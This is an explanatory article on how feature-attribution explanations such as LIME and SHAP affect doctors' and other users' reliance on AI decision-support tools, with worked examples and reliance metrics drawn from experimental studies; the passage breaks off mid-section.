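# Modifying AI explanations to calibrate user trust in decision-support tools

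## Explanations, trust and reliance in decision-support tools

A decision-support tool is a program that recommends an answer and leaves the decision to a person. Such tools exist for medical diagnosis, law enforcement, investment and many other fields, and many run on machine-learning models that even specialists struggle to interpret. Designers therefore often put an explanation next to the recommendation. This is usually a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces after the model has made its prediction.

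Suppose a model reads a patient's record and recommends a diagnosis of flu. The screen lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu, and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor then accepts or overrules the diagnosis. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) used almost the same example in *Why Should I Trust You?* to introduce their explanation method, LIME. They expected the list of symptoms to help the doctor decide whether to believe the model. Much later research has studied whether such explanations do help, and what to change when they don't.

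### How LIME and SHAP put numbers on features

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) are feature attribution methods, which give each input feature a number for how much it pushed the prediction up or down. Both work on any model because they only need to feed it inputs and read its outputs. *Explainable AI in healthcare* (2026), a systematic review of 36 studies, counted about 21 that used SHAP and about 11 that used LIME. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), a study with cardiovascular clinicians, attributes this lead more to SHAP's popularity than to any systematic comparison of methods.

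To illustrate the arithmetic with an invented example, suppose the flu model gives the following probabilities when different sets of items in the patient's record are replaced with typical values from other patients.

| Items present in the record | Predicted probability of flu |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| Sneezing | 0.60 |
| Headache | 0.50 |
| No fatigue | 0.30 |
| Sneezing, headache | 0.74 |
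| Sneezing, no fatigue | 0.48 |
| Headache, no fatigue | 0.34 |
| All three (the real patient) | 0.56 |

LIME makes altered copies of the patient by deleting items at random, asks the model for a prediction on each copy, and gives more weight to the copies that stay close to the original. It then fits a simple linear model to these weighted points. The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for

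$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g\in G}\;\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

where *f* is the original model, *x* the patient, *z* an altered copy, and *z′* a row of ones and zeros marking which items remain in that copy. *G* is the family of linear models and *g* a candidate from it. *D* measures the distance between copy and patient, σ sets how wide the neighborhood is, and Ω penalizes complexity. In practice Ω caps the number of features in the explanation, so that the doctor sees six symptoms instead of sixty.

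With three features there are only eight possible copies, and LIME can use each one once. If a copy's weight falls to a third with each deleted item, the best-fitting line is 0.4225 + 0.215 for sneezing + 0.085 for headache − 0.16 for no fatigue. The total is 0.5625, close to the model's 0.56. If the weight halves instead, the coefficient for no fatigue is about −0.153. With many features LIME has to draw a random sample of copies, so the coefficients can also vary between samples. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a tutorial for clinical researchers, warns about both problems and adds that LIME is unstable for patients near the model's decision boundary, where the model is least sure.

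SHAP takes its rule from game theory. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from an empty record and add the features one at a time. Each time a feature enters, they note how far the prediction moves. The order matters (a headache may mean more once the model has the sneezing), so they average over all possible orders, which comes to

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,\big(|F|-|S|-1\big)!}{|F|!}\,\Big(f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\Big)$$

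Here *F* is the set of all features, *S* runs over the subsets that leave out feature *i*, and *f*(*S*) is the model's expected prediction when only the features in *S* are available. For sneezing, the table gives

$$\tfrac13(0.60-0.40)+\tfrac16(0.74-0.50)+\tfrac16(0.48-0.30)+\tfrac13(0.56-0.34)=0.21$$

The same sum yields +0.09 for headache and −0.14 for no fatigue. Adding all three numbers to 0.40, the prediction for a patient about whom nothing is known (SHAP's base value), gives exactly 0.56. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that only one rule of this additive form combines it with two other properties: a missing feature gets zero, and a feature never gets a smaller number when its effect on the model grows. LIME's usual weights violate at least one of these properties. Lundberg and Lee also derived the weights that make a LIME-style regression return the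 Shapley values. This version, Kernel SHAP, works on any model.

The number of feature subsets SHAP has to consider doubles with every added feature, so real implementations approximate. Most models also cannot accept missing feature values, and the usual way of filling them in assumes that features are independent, which sneezing and headaches are not. Even a perfect attribution describes only what moved the prediction, not whether the patient has flu.

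### Trust, reliance and calibration

The terms used to describe how doctors respond to decision-support tools come largely from research on autopilots and industrial control. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the user's expectation that the system will help achieve the user's goals when the outcome is uncertain and something is at stake. Reliance is the behavior of following or rejecting the system. An operator may trust a machine but not use it because there is no time to switch it on, or distrust it but use it anyway because the alternative takes too much effort.

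Overreliance means following advice that is wrong. Lee and See's example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. Underreliance means rejecting advice that is right, as operators in some paper mills did when they refused to use automated controllers. Both terms refer to behavior. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) insist that this holds for language models too, so a programmer who pastes in insecure generated code has overrelied, whatever the programmer felt about the tool. Asking people how much they trust a system is therefore a poor substitute for watching what they do. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that trust ratings do not show whether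 people rely on advice appropriately.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) gives a causal definition of the trust a designer should want. A system is trustworthy with respect to a stated "contract", such as giving correct diagnoses, if it is capable of keeping that contract. A user's trust is warranted if it is caused by the system's trustworthiness, so that changing the trustworthiness would change the trust. Suppose the doctor trusts the flu model because its screen looks polished. The model may deserve this trust, since well-funded projects tend to have both good screens and good models. But the trust is unwarranted, because the doctor would still trust the model if it got worse and the screen stayed the same. The definition suggests testing for warranted trust by measuring trust, secretly making the model worse or better, and then measuring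 trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

An explanation can produce unwarranted trust as easily as a polished screen can. A SHAP chart computed from a bad model looks just as tidy as one computed from a good model, so a doctor's trust is unwarranted if it comes from the chart's tidiness. Jacovi and colleagues therefore revise the common claim that explanations exist to increase trust, arguing that an explanation should increase trust in a trustworthy system and distrust in an untrustworthy one.

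For example, suppose the model advises on 100 patients and is right about 75 of them. Every case is a choice between flu and no flu, so rejecting wrong advice gives the right answer.

| The doctor's behavior | Right advice followed (of 75) | Wrong advice followed (of 25) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows 60% of all advice | 45 | 15 | 55 |
| Follows 80% of all advice | 60 | 20 | 65 |
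| Follows 80% of right and 20% of wrong advice | 60 | 5 | 80 |

When the doctor goes from following 60% of all advice to following 80%, trust in the model rises and the doctor makes ten more correct decisions. But the doctor is no better at spotting the model's mistakes and now follows five more of them. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would have counted this increase in trust as a success. A doctor can beat the model's own 75 correct decisions only by following right advice more often than wrong advice. Researchers call it complementary performance when the person and the model together do better than either alone.

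All this assumes that advice is either right or wrong. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, report that trust calibration is still the dominant framing for AI-assisted decisions, and they object to using it where goals and options are unsettled. In their example, a hiker asks a tool for the shorter path, gets a correct answer, and then slips in a storm on a route without shelter. Better-calibrated trust in the tool would not have helped. They accept the framing for well-defined problems, such as the flu diagnosis. Advice from a language model often doesn't fit it, because a single reply can be partly right, and a user can accept its argument while ignoring its conclusion.

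### The original expectation

From the start, researchers hoped that explanations would calibrate trust. DARPA, the American defense research agency, set up a program to create AI systems that users could understand and "appropriately trust" (Gunning and Aha, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program*). Ribeiro and colleagues reasoned that people can use knowledge of their field to assess a prediction, so a doctor who sees the model's reasons can judge whether they are sensible.

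In their best-known demonstration, they deliberately trained a model to tell huskies from wolves using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow, and it learned to detect snow. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students said they trusted the model; afterwards, 3 did. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. This is good evidence that an explanation can expose a gross flaw in a *model*. Ribeiro and colleagues studied trust in single predictions, the doctor's problem, only in a simulation. They declared a random quarter of the features untrustworthy and programmed artificial users to discount exactly those features, so the simulation did not test whether people would notice untrustworthy features themselves.

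An explanation can show strong contributions even when the model is unsure. This weakens another argument, that doubtful cases might produce explanations lukewarm enough to make the user wary. For the flu patient, the model's confidence (its own estimate of the probability that its answer is right) is only 56%, yet sneezing contributes +0.21 and the absence of fatigue −0.14. These large contributions pull in opposite directions and leave the total near the middle. Suppose a second patient has the same two symptoms, with attributions of +0.21 and +0.09, and is also exhausted, with an attribution of +0.22. The predicted probability rises to 0.92, but sneezing is still one of the top two reasons for flu, at the same strength. A doctor who judges the explanation by asking whether sneezing is a sensible sign of flu will say yes both times.

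### An early direct test

Three IBM researchers, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), tested this expectation with people in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. They knew of no earlier test of it in AI-assisted decisions. In both of their experiments, participants used eight facts about a person, such as age, occupation and marital status, to guess whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The facts came from real entries in the 1994 US census.

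Earlier studies had often paired a strong model with participants who were very poor at the task, so participants could do well by simply following the model. Zhang and colleagues wanted to narrow this gap. Beside each fact about a person, they showed how many people in ten with that attribute earned above the income threshold, and they gave every participant 20 practice cases with feedback. They also paid 5 cents for each correct final answer and deducted 2 for each wrong one. The 40 main cases were split equally among five bands of model confidence, from 50–60% to 90–100%, so low-confidence predictions were far more common than in ordinary use. For each case, participants made their own guess, saw information from the model, and then chose which answer to submit.

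The first experiment tested confidence scores on 72 crowd workers. Some saw how many times out of ten the model was correct on similar individuals, and others did not. Zhang and colleagues had checked that these figures matched the model's actual success rate. They crossed this with two other variations, making eight groups of nine. Half of the participants had to delegate without seeing the model's prediction, and half worked with a model that they knew lacked marital status, the most informative fact.

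Zhang and colleagues say they measured trust, but both of their measures record behavior and so capture reliance. The stricter measure is the switch percentage, the share of cases in which participants gave up their own guess for the model's different one or, in the groups that could not see the model's prediction, delegated the case to the model. Without confidence scores, participants switched about equally often whether the model's confidence was very high or close to chance. With the scores, they switched markedly more when confidence exceeded 80%, and apparently a little less when it was under 60%. The interaction between showing the score and the score's level was strong (p < .001), and it held even for participants who delegated without seeing the prediction. Knowing that the model lacked a fact made no detectable difference to how often participants used the model.

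The second experiment replaced the confidence score with a SHAP chart. Orange bars showed facts that raised the predicted chance of a high income, blue bars showed facts that lowered it, and a light blue bar showed the base value. Zhang and colleagues compared nine new participants who saw the charts with two matching groups from the first experiment, one that had seen only the prediction and one that had also seen the confidence score. People with the chart switched at about the same rate at every level of confidence, as did people who saw only the prediction (p = .66 for the difference between the two groups). The confidence group switched more than either. Accuracy was slightly lower with the chart, but the difference was well within chance.

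With only nine people in the chart group, the result cannot exclude a modest benefit from explanations, and the comparison was not randomized because that group joined later. Still, groups of the same size were enough to reveal the effect of confidence scores, so any effect of the charts was probably much smaller. Zhang and colleagues' guess at the cause fits the arithmetic of the flu patients. Comparing the orange bars with the blue would have revealed the model's uncertainty, but people without training may not have thought to do so. Marital status often topped the list, and it is a plausible reason for a high income whether the model's confidence is high or low. Zhang and colleagues also allowed that some participants found the chart too much to take in, or ignored it.

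Showing confidence scores made participants' reliance follow the model's reliability more closely, but it did not make final decisions more accurate. In the first experiment, participants alone were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate in every confidence band. Participants who distrusted the model when its score was low had no better judgment to use instead, because the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people. When the model's confidence was high, following it was useful, but participants' own predictions had seldom differed from the model's. Calibrated reliance can improve decisions only if the person is more accurate than the model in at least some of the cases where the model is weak. Zhang and colleagues had tried to give participants such an advantage by withholding marital status from one of the models, but this reduced that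 model's accuracy by only one percentage point, from 84% to 83%.

They also reexamined a study by Lai and Tan in which explanations had improved people's detection of deceptive texts. The model in that study was right 87% of the time, while unaided people were right 51% of the time. Explanations had made participants accept more of the model's answers, both correct and incorrect, which was bound to raise accuracy because the model was so much more accurate than they were. Bansal and colleagues later found that explanations also increased acceptance of both correct and incorrect answers when people and the model were closer in accuracy.

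The 2020 experiments are dated and involved crowd workers, small stakes and one style of chart, but their findings on standard attributions have held up fairly well. In their 2026 review, Raees and Papangelis list feature-based explanations among the interventions with no effect on appropriate reliance, based on two studies. Other kinds of explanation have done better. In a question-answering experiment, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations citing specific evidence from the question raised appropriate switching by 12%.

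### What a designer can change

Zhang and colleagues concluded that an explanation meant to calibrate trust in single predictions has to be sensitive to how uncertain each prediction is. To achieve this in the flu tool, a designer can change the explanation without changing the diagnostic model. Each bar could include a range showing how much it would change if LIME drew a new sample. The designer could introduce the same 56% with either "this is flu" or "this may be flu". The explanation could present the case against flu as fully as the case for it. It could also leave out the sneezing, which the doctor already knows about, and include a test result that is easy to miss in the record. The designer could show the explanation only after the doctor has settled on a diagnosis, or only for patients the doctor is likely to misdiagnose.

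## Measuring whether reliance follows reliability

Before choosing among these changes, a designer needs to decide what would count as an improvement. "Better-calibrated trust" is too vague, because two reasonable measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A usable target specifies how often the tool and the doctor are each right on their own, how bad each kind of error is, and which measurements should change. For the flu tool, the target might be for doctors to follow 25% of wrong advice instead of 40%, while their acceptance of right advice falls by no more than two percentage points.

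### Acceptance of right and wrong advice

The simplest measures are two rates, one for right advice and one for wrong:

$$H=\frac{\text{right recommendations accepted}}{\text{right recommendations given}},\qquad F=\frac{\text{wrong recommendations accepted}}{\text{wrong recommendations given}}$$

The share of the tool's wrong answers that the user accepts, *F*, measures overreliance. If *H* is the share of its right answers that the user accepts, 1 − *H* measures underreliance. On yes-or-no questions, if the tool is right in a share *p* of cases, the user is right in a share *pH* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*).

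Suppose the flu tool is right in 80 of 100 cases and the designer tests two explanations. With explanation A, doctors accept 90% of right advice and 70% of wrong advice. With explanation B, they accept 80% and 40%.

| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 72 | 6 | 78 |
| Explanation B | 64 | 12 | 76 |
| Accepting everything | 80 | 0 | 80 |

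B's doctors catch twice as many of the tool's mistakes as A's, but they also reject eight more correct recommendations, so they make fewer correct decisions overall. Accepting every recommendation would produce more correct decisions than either group makes. A designer who looked only at accuracy would therefore prefer A to B, and would prefer following the tool without consulting a doctor to both.

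Designers need to know whether explanations affect acceptance differently when advice is right than when it is wrong, and an overall score can hide this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised a score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the tool merged its inputs into one recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each kind of input. But participants overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%), so the gain came from cases in which the advice was right. The explanations' effect on acceptance did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice (p = .387).

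### Discrimination and acceptance bias

Signal detection theory separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to AI advice. One can picture each recommendation leaving the user with an impression of how likely it is to be right. Right recommendations make a stronger impression on average, but the two bell curves overlap, and the user accepts whatever exceeds some threshold. Discrimination, *d′*, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Acceptance bias, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the point halfway between them. If *z* converts a rate into the matching position on a standard bell curve,

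$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\big[z(H)+z(F)\big]$$

A *d′* of zero means users accept right and wrong advice equally often. A negative *c* means they lean toward accepting advice, and a positive *c* means they lean toward rejecting it.

For explanation A, *z*(0.90) = 1.282 and *z*(0.70) = 0.524, so *d′* is about 0.76 and *c* about −0.90. For B, *z*(0.80) = 0.842 and *z*(0.40) = −0.253, so *d′* is about 1.10 and *c* about −0.29. The doctors given explanation B are better at telling right advice from wrong, but they are too reluctant to accept advice from a tool that is right 80% of the time.

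*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the best threshold when people check AI-assisted work for errors. Adapted to accepting advice, it becomes

$$\beta^*=\frac{1-p}{p}\times\frac{\text{cost of following wrong advice}}{\text{cost of rejecting right advice}},\qquad c^*=\frac{\ln\beta^*}{d'}$$

The user should accept a recommendation if the impression it makes is at least *β\** times as likely to come from right advice as from wrong advice. If accepting wrong advice is as bad as rejecting right advice, *β\** is 0.25, and the best *c* for B's doctors is −1.27. At that threshold they would accept 97% of right advice and 76% of wrong advice, and make about 82 correct decisions, two more than the tool alone. A's doctors would make only 80.4 at their best threshold. So the designer has reason to keep B and tell doctors how often the tool is right, in the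 hope that they become more willing to accept its advice.

The two errors are rarely equally harmful. Suppose following wrong advice does *k* times as much harm as rejecting right advice. If each rejection of right advice counts as one unit of harm, the total is 8 + 14*k* under A, 16 + 8*k* under B, and 20*k* if users accept everything. Accepting everything does the least harm when *k* is below 4/3, and B does the least when *k* is above 4/3. A never does less harm than both alternatives, even though it has higher accuracy than B.

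In diagnosis, *k* also depends on what the tool recommends. Missing a case of flu may be worse than treating a patient who doesn't have it. If so, *k* is above 1 for a "no flu" recommendation, where following wrong advice means missing a case, and below 1 for a "flu" recommendation, where it means unnecessary treatment. The designer should therefore calculate acceptance rates and the harm from errors separately for the two recommendations.

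A low *d′* can result from a poor explanation or from doctors not reading it, and *d′* alone doesn't distinguish the two. B's doctors would produce A's rates if they accepted a random half of all recommendations unread and treated the other half as before. In that case, the designer might waste effort rewriting an explanation that works well for anyone who reads it. Small counts are also a problem, since a rate of 0 or 1 makes *d′* infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to the number accepted and one case to the total, so a doctor who rejects all five wrong recommendations gets an *F* of 0.5/6, or about 0.08.

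### The user's first answer

Both acceptance rates count any agreement with the tool as acceptance. A doctor who never looks at the tool and diagnoses 70% of patients correctly, whether or not the tool is right about them, would match 70% of the right recommendations and 30% of the wrong ones. This gives a *d′* of 1.05, so the doctor appears to discriminate between right and wrong advice almost as well as B's doctors do.

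Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by asking for an answer before showing the advice and for a final answer afterwards. They count only the cases in which the first answer and the advice conflict. If the two already match, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also points out, nobody can tell whether the user relied on the tool or on their own judgment. Two rates remain:

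$$\text{relative AI reliance}=\frac{\text{switches from a wrong first answer to right advice}}{\text{cases with a wrong first answer and right advice}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance}=\frac{\text{right first answers kept against wrong advice}}{\text{cases with a right first answer and wrong advice}}$$

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance ideally both equal 1. Among conflicts between the person and the AI, relative AI reliance is the hit rate *H*, and one minus relative self-reliance is the false-alarm rate *F*. *d′* and *c* can be calculated directly from these rates, as Berger and colleagues do.

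The rates also determine when a person and a tool achieve complementary performance. Let RAIR and RSR be the two rates, *n*<sub>R</sub> the number of conflicts in which the advice is right, and *n*<sub>W</sub> the number in which it is wrong. Assume that users leave agreed answers alone. The pair beats the tool if RSR × *n*<sub>W</sub> exceeds (1 − RAIR) × *n*<sub>R</sub>, that is, if the user rejects more wrong recommendations than right ones. The pair beats the user alone if RAIR × *n*<sub>R</sub> exceeds (1 − RSR) × *n*<sub>W</sub>.

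Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 199 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half of the participants saw only the model's verdict, and half also saw LIME explanations that highlighted influential words. The model was 86% accurate, but the researchers chose 16 reviews, half of which it misclassified, so that participants would see enough wrong advice. With explanations, relative AI reliance rose from 29.6% to 38.9% (p = .05), and relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, a change well within what chance could produce. Neither group achieved complementary performance.

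Without explanations, participants adopted 30% of the right advice that contradicted their first answers and 28% of the wrong advice. These similar rates suggest that the high self-reliance came mostly from participants keeping their first answers, whether or not the advice was right. Schemmer and colleagues instead took it as a sign that participants could recognize wrong advice. Calculated from the group averages, *d′* was about 0.04 without explanations and 0.23 with them, so explanations may have improved participants' ability to tell right advice from wrong, but from a level near zero. Schemmer and colleagues also argued that participants had not simply accepted more advice, because self-reliance did not fall significantly. However, a nonsignificant drop is weak evidence that there was no drop, and they did not report a test of whether the explanations affected responses to right and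 wrong advice differently.

Berger and colleagues applied the same approach to ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When advice contradicted people's first answer, they adopted it 34% of the time if it was right and resisted it 80% of the time if it was wrong. These averages correspond to a *d′* of about 0.4 and a *c* of about +0.6, meaning that people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and leaned toward rejecting advice, although the models were right 77% of the time. In 16 further conditions with explanations, drawn from four of the datasets, neither *d′* nor *c* changed in a consistent direction. So explanations do not always raise acceptance, though several experiments have found that they do.

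People who commit to an answer before seeing a tool's advice may be less open to that advice, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the low rates of AI reliance they observed. Asking for a first answer also makes the procedure different from many real tools, which show advice immediately. Researchers can instead have a separate group answer the same cases without advice and estimate from those answers how often users would have disagreed with the tool, as Berger and colleagues did for datasets in which nobody had answered twice. This method leaves the task unchanged but cannot show whether any particular person changed their mind.

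### Stated confidence

A doctor who follows a doubtful recommendation may still order another test if they know it is doubtful. To capture this, the designer can ask for the doctor's confidence in each final answer, as a percentage, and compare it with how often the answers are right. Calibration error sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\text{calibration error}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|$$

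where group *b* contains *n<sub>b</sub>* of the *N* answers. Suppose a doctor states 90% confidence in 50 diagnoses and gets 40 of them right, and states 60% confidence in another 50 and gets 35 right. Average confidence and overall accuracy are both 75%, yet the calibration error is 10 percentage points, because the doctor is overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other.

A person can have a low calibration error without being able to tell the tool's right answers from its wrong ones. A doctor who accepts everything from a tool that is right 80% of the time, and says "80% sure" each time, has a calibration error of zero. The measure is useful only alongside *d′*. It also needs plenty of answers in each group, since chance alone produces gaps between confidence and accuracy even for a perfectly calibrated person. The seven-point confidence scale that Schemmer and colleagues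 used would not work for this measure, because a 5 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular accuracy.

### Relying too often and relying in the wrong cases

B's doctors could make more correct decisions by accepting more advice, even though they already seem to rely on it too much, following it 40% of the time when it is wrong. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, attribute such contradictions to judging each choice by how it turned out. If nine in ten recommendations of a certain kind are right, following one of them is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong.

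They define the reliance level as the probability that a person's final answer matches the advice when the advice conflicts with the person's own answer. They then compare real users with an imaginary rational decision-maker, who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and picks one. This yields four scores:

- *R*<sub>0</sub>, the baseline, comes from always following whichever of the two, user or tool, is better on average.
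- *R*, the benchmark, comes from making the best choice in every case.
- *R<sub>γ</sub>* is the best score possible for someone who follows the tool exactly as often as the real users did.
- *S* is the score that the real users achieved.

$$\text{reliance loss}=\frac{R-R_\gamma}{R-R_0},\qquad \text{discrimination loss}=\frac{R_\gamma-S}{R-R_0}$$

Suppose a doctor and the flu tool agree on 60 of 100 patients and are right about 56 of them. They disagree on the other 40. Twenty of these patients have typical records, where the tool is right 90% of the time, and 20 have unusual records, where it is right 30% of the time. The doctor follows the tool in 24 of the 40 disagreements.

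| Policy | Follows tool, typical records (of 20) | Follows tool, unusual records (of 20) | Expected correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the tool (*R*<sub>0</sub>) | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Best choice in every case (*R*) | 20 | 0 | 88 |
| Best choice at the doctor's reliance level (*R<sub>γ</sub>*) | 20 | 4 | 86.4 |
| The doctor (*S*) | 16 | 8 | 81.6 |

The reliance loss is 1.6/8, or 20%, and the discrimination loss is 4.8/8, or 60%. The doctor relies on the tool slightly too often, but correcting that would recover at most 1.6 decisions, while following the tool for the right patients would recover three times as many.

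Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in data from Bansal and colleagues' experiment with questions from the American law school admission test. Nearly all of the loss in performance came from accepting the model's advice on the wrong questions. Participants also followed the model more often than was ideal, which Bansal and colleagues had suspected was why explanations did not help, but this reduced performance very little. Explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss. Guo and colleagues concluded that explanations should help users identify cases where the model is likely to fail, and that adjusting overall trust would achieve less.

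The benchmark can also show that an experiment had almost no chance of producing complementary performance. In Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, the model was so much better than the participants that even the rational decision-maker gained almost nothing from the participants' answers. An explanation that didn't produce complementary performance in that study might still do so in another setting.

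The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different, as with hotel reviews or exam questions, because nobody can count how often the model is right on a given kind of case. Guo and colleagues' main calculation in effect assumes that the rational decision-maker knows the outcomes. This sets the benchmark too high, so some of the discrimination loss may come from outcomes no user could have foreseen. They repeated the analysis after grouping similar cases, which sets the benchmark too low, and reached the same conclusions. The finding that the discrimination loss is larger than the reliance loss is therefore more certain than the estimate of its size.

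### Making the model worse on purpose

Good scores on these measures do not show that users would notice if the tool deteriorated. The designer can check this with the test that follows from Jacovi and colleagues' definition of warranted trust, measuring reliance instead of trust. For the flu tool, the designer could train a second model that is right in only 60 of 100 cases and run both models on the same past patients, so no patient is harmed. Both models use the same screen design and explanation method. The designer randomly assigns each doctor to one model without saying which. If the doctors get no feedback on their diagnoses, they can detect the difference only from the recommendations and explanations. Repeating the comparison without explanations shows how much of the fall in reliance the explanations cause.

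The models have to differ greatly in accuracy for a change in reliance to be visible. A drop of one percentage point, as when Zhang and colleagues removed marital status from their income model, would be too small.

Total acceptance should fall even if doctors treat right and wrong advice as before, because more of the advice is now wrong. It would drop from 72% to 64% at B's rates and from 86% to 82% at A's. The drop is larger under B because doctors there discriminate better between right and wrong advice. To find out whether doctors have also become warier of the tool in general, the designer can compare acceptance on patients for whom both models give the same recommendation and nearly the same explanation. If doctors with the worse model accept less advice on these patients too, something they saw in other cases has lowered their trust.

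A designer can also keep the model the same and make the explanation uninformative. Lai and Tan did this by highlighting random words in some of their hotel reviews. According to Guo and colleagues, participants accepted more of the model's verdicts with random highlighting than with no explanation. The highlighting contained no information about the model, so the added reliance was unwarranted, even though it improved participants' accuracy because the model was usually right.

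### What studies measure in practice

The 2026 review by Raees and Papangelis shows that researchers are far from agreeing on how to measure appropriate reliance. Of 729 search results, the review kept only the 22 experiments that measured it objectively. Sixteen of these reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 overreliance, 10 relative AI reliance, 9 relative self-reliance and 8 underreliance. At least five studies therefore measured how often people followed wrong advice but not how often they rejected right advice, so general suspicion could have passed for good judgment in their results. The review's list of metrics does not include *d′*, *c* or calibration error.

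The same behavior also goes by different names. Suppose a doctor first diagnoses "no flu", the tool correctly predicts "flu", and the doctor switches. Ten of the studies follow a scheme in which this is "appropriate reliance". Another ten use Schemmer and colleagues' scheme, in which it is "correct AI reliance". The remaining two use a framework about technology's influence on its users, in which it is "beneficial over-reliance".

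Studies may use the same name for a measure but divide by different totals. Suppose the tool is wrong about 20 patients. The doctor's first answer is wrong for 12 of them and right for 8, and the doctor switches to the tool's answer for 4 of those 8. For another 16 patients, the tool is right and the doctor's first answer is wrong.

| Definition of overreliance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
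| Share of all wrong advice that the final answer matches | 16/20 | 80% |
| Share of right first answers given up for wrong advice | 4/8 | 50% |
| The same four cases as a share of all initial conflicts | 4/24 | 17% |

Raees and Papangelis's appendix gives the last definition. Because the definitions differ, one study could report 80% and another 17% for identical behavior.

Twenty of the 22 studies also collected ratings of trust, confidence or similar impressions. But in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance explained only 18% of the variation in how often participants followed the AI. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, relative AI reliance rose by nine percentage points with explanations, while average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without them and 4.40 with them.

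Even a trust rating that perfectly predicted whether people accept advice would not show whether they accept the right advice. Schemmer and colleagues found that participants with higher trust adopted more right advice but also gave up more right answers when the model was wrong. Ratings of the explanation can mislead in a similar way. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) reports an experiment with 274 participants in which explanations containing examples of similar cases appeared to make the model's predictions easier to interpret but were also associated with more reliance on wrong advice.

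## Finding out why an existing explanation fails

Suppose a trial of the flu tool finds, as many such trials have, that doctors who see the SHAP chart follow more of the tool's advice, whether it is right or wrong. The chart may contain nothing that distinguishes right advice from wrong. It may contain that information in a form that takes as much work to use as diagnosing the patient from scratch. Or doctors may barely read the chart and assume the tool is competent because it gives reasons.

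How to fix an explanation depends on why it fails. A simpler chart saves effort, but it can't supply missing information, and doctors who accept advice because it comes with a chart would probably accept it with a simpler chart too. To tell these causes apart, the designer can calculate from past cases how much a perfect user would gain from the chart. The designer can also measure whether checking the chart is quicker than doing without it, and test how doctors respond to a different patient's chart.

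### Does the explanation contain useful information?

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, provide a way to do the calculation, using the same kind of rational benchmark that Guo and Hullman had helped develop for measuring reliance. They start from a decision problem, which consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, and a score *u* for each action in each state. As in the reliance benchmark, a perfect user knows the odds and picks the action with the highest expected score. If this user sees information *V*, the average score is

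$$R_V=\mathbb{E}_{v}\Big[\max_{a}\;\mathbb{E}\big[u(a,s)\mid V=v\big]\Big]$$

Let *X* be the patient's full record, *A* the decisions real users make without the explanation, and ∅ the absence of information about the individual patient. *B* is the average score of real users. The framework defines three values.

| Value | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | *R<sub>X</sub>* − *R*<sub>∅</sub> | The most anyone could gain by using the record perfectly instead of treating all cases alike |
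| Human-complementary | *R<sub>X</sub>* − *R<sub>A</sub>* | The part of that gain that users' own decisions don't already capture |
| Behavioral | *B* with the explanation − *B* without it | The improvement in real users' decisions |

The theoretic value does not depend on the explanation. A SHAP chart is computed from the record and the model's prediction, so a perfect user who has both learns nothing from it. Explanations can help people only because people don't extract everything from the record themselves. The theoretic value therefore limits how much any explanation can help, and if it is low, the designer should not expect much from any explanation for that task.

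To judge an explanation *Z*, Guo and colleagues calculate *R<sub>A,Z</sub>* − *R<sub>A</sub>*, which is how much a perfect user would gain from seeing the explanation alongside people's own decisions. In the flu example, the state is whether the tool's recommendation is right, and a user scores one point for accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice. Suppose doctors have judged 100 past patients without the chart. The designer then generates the charts and sorts them by whether a test result or a symptom is at the top.

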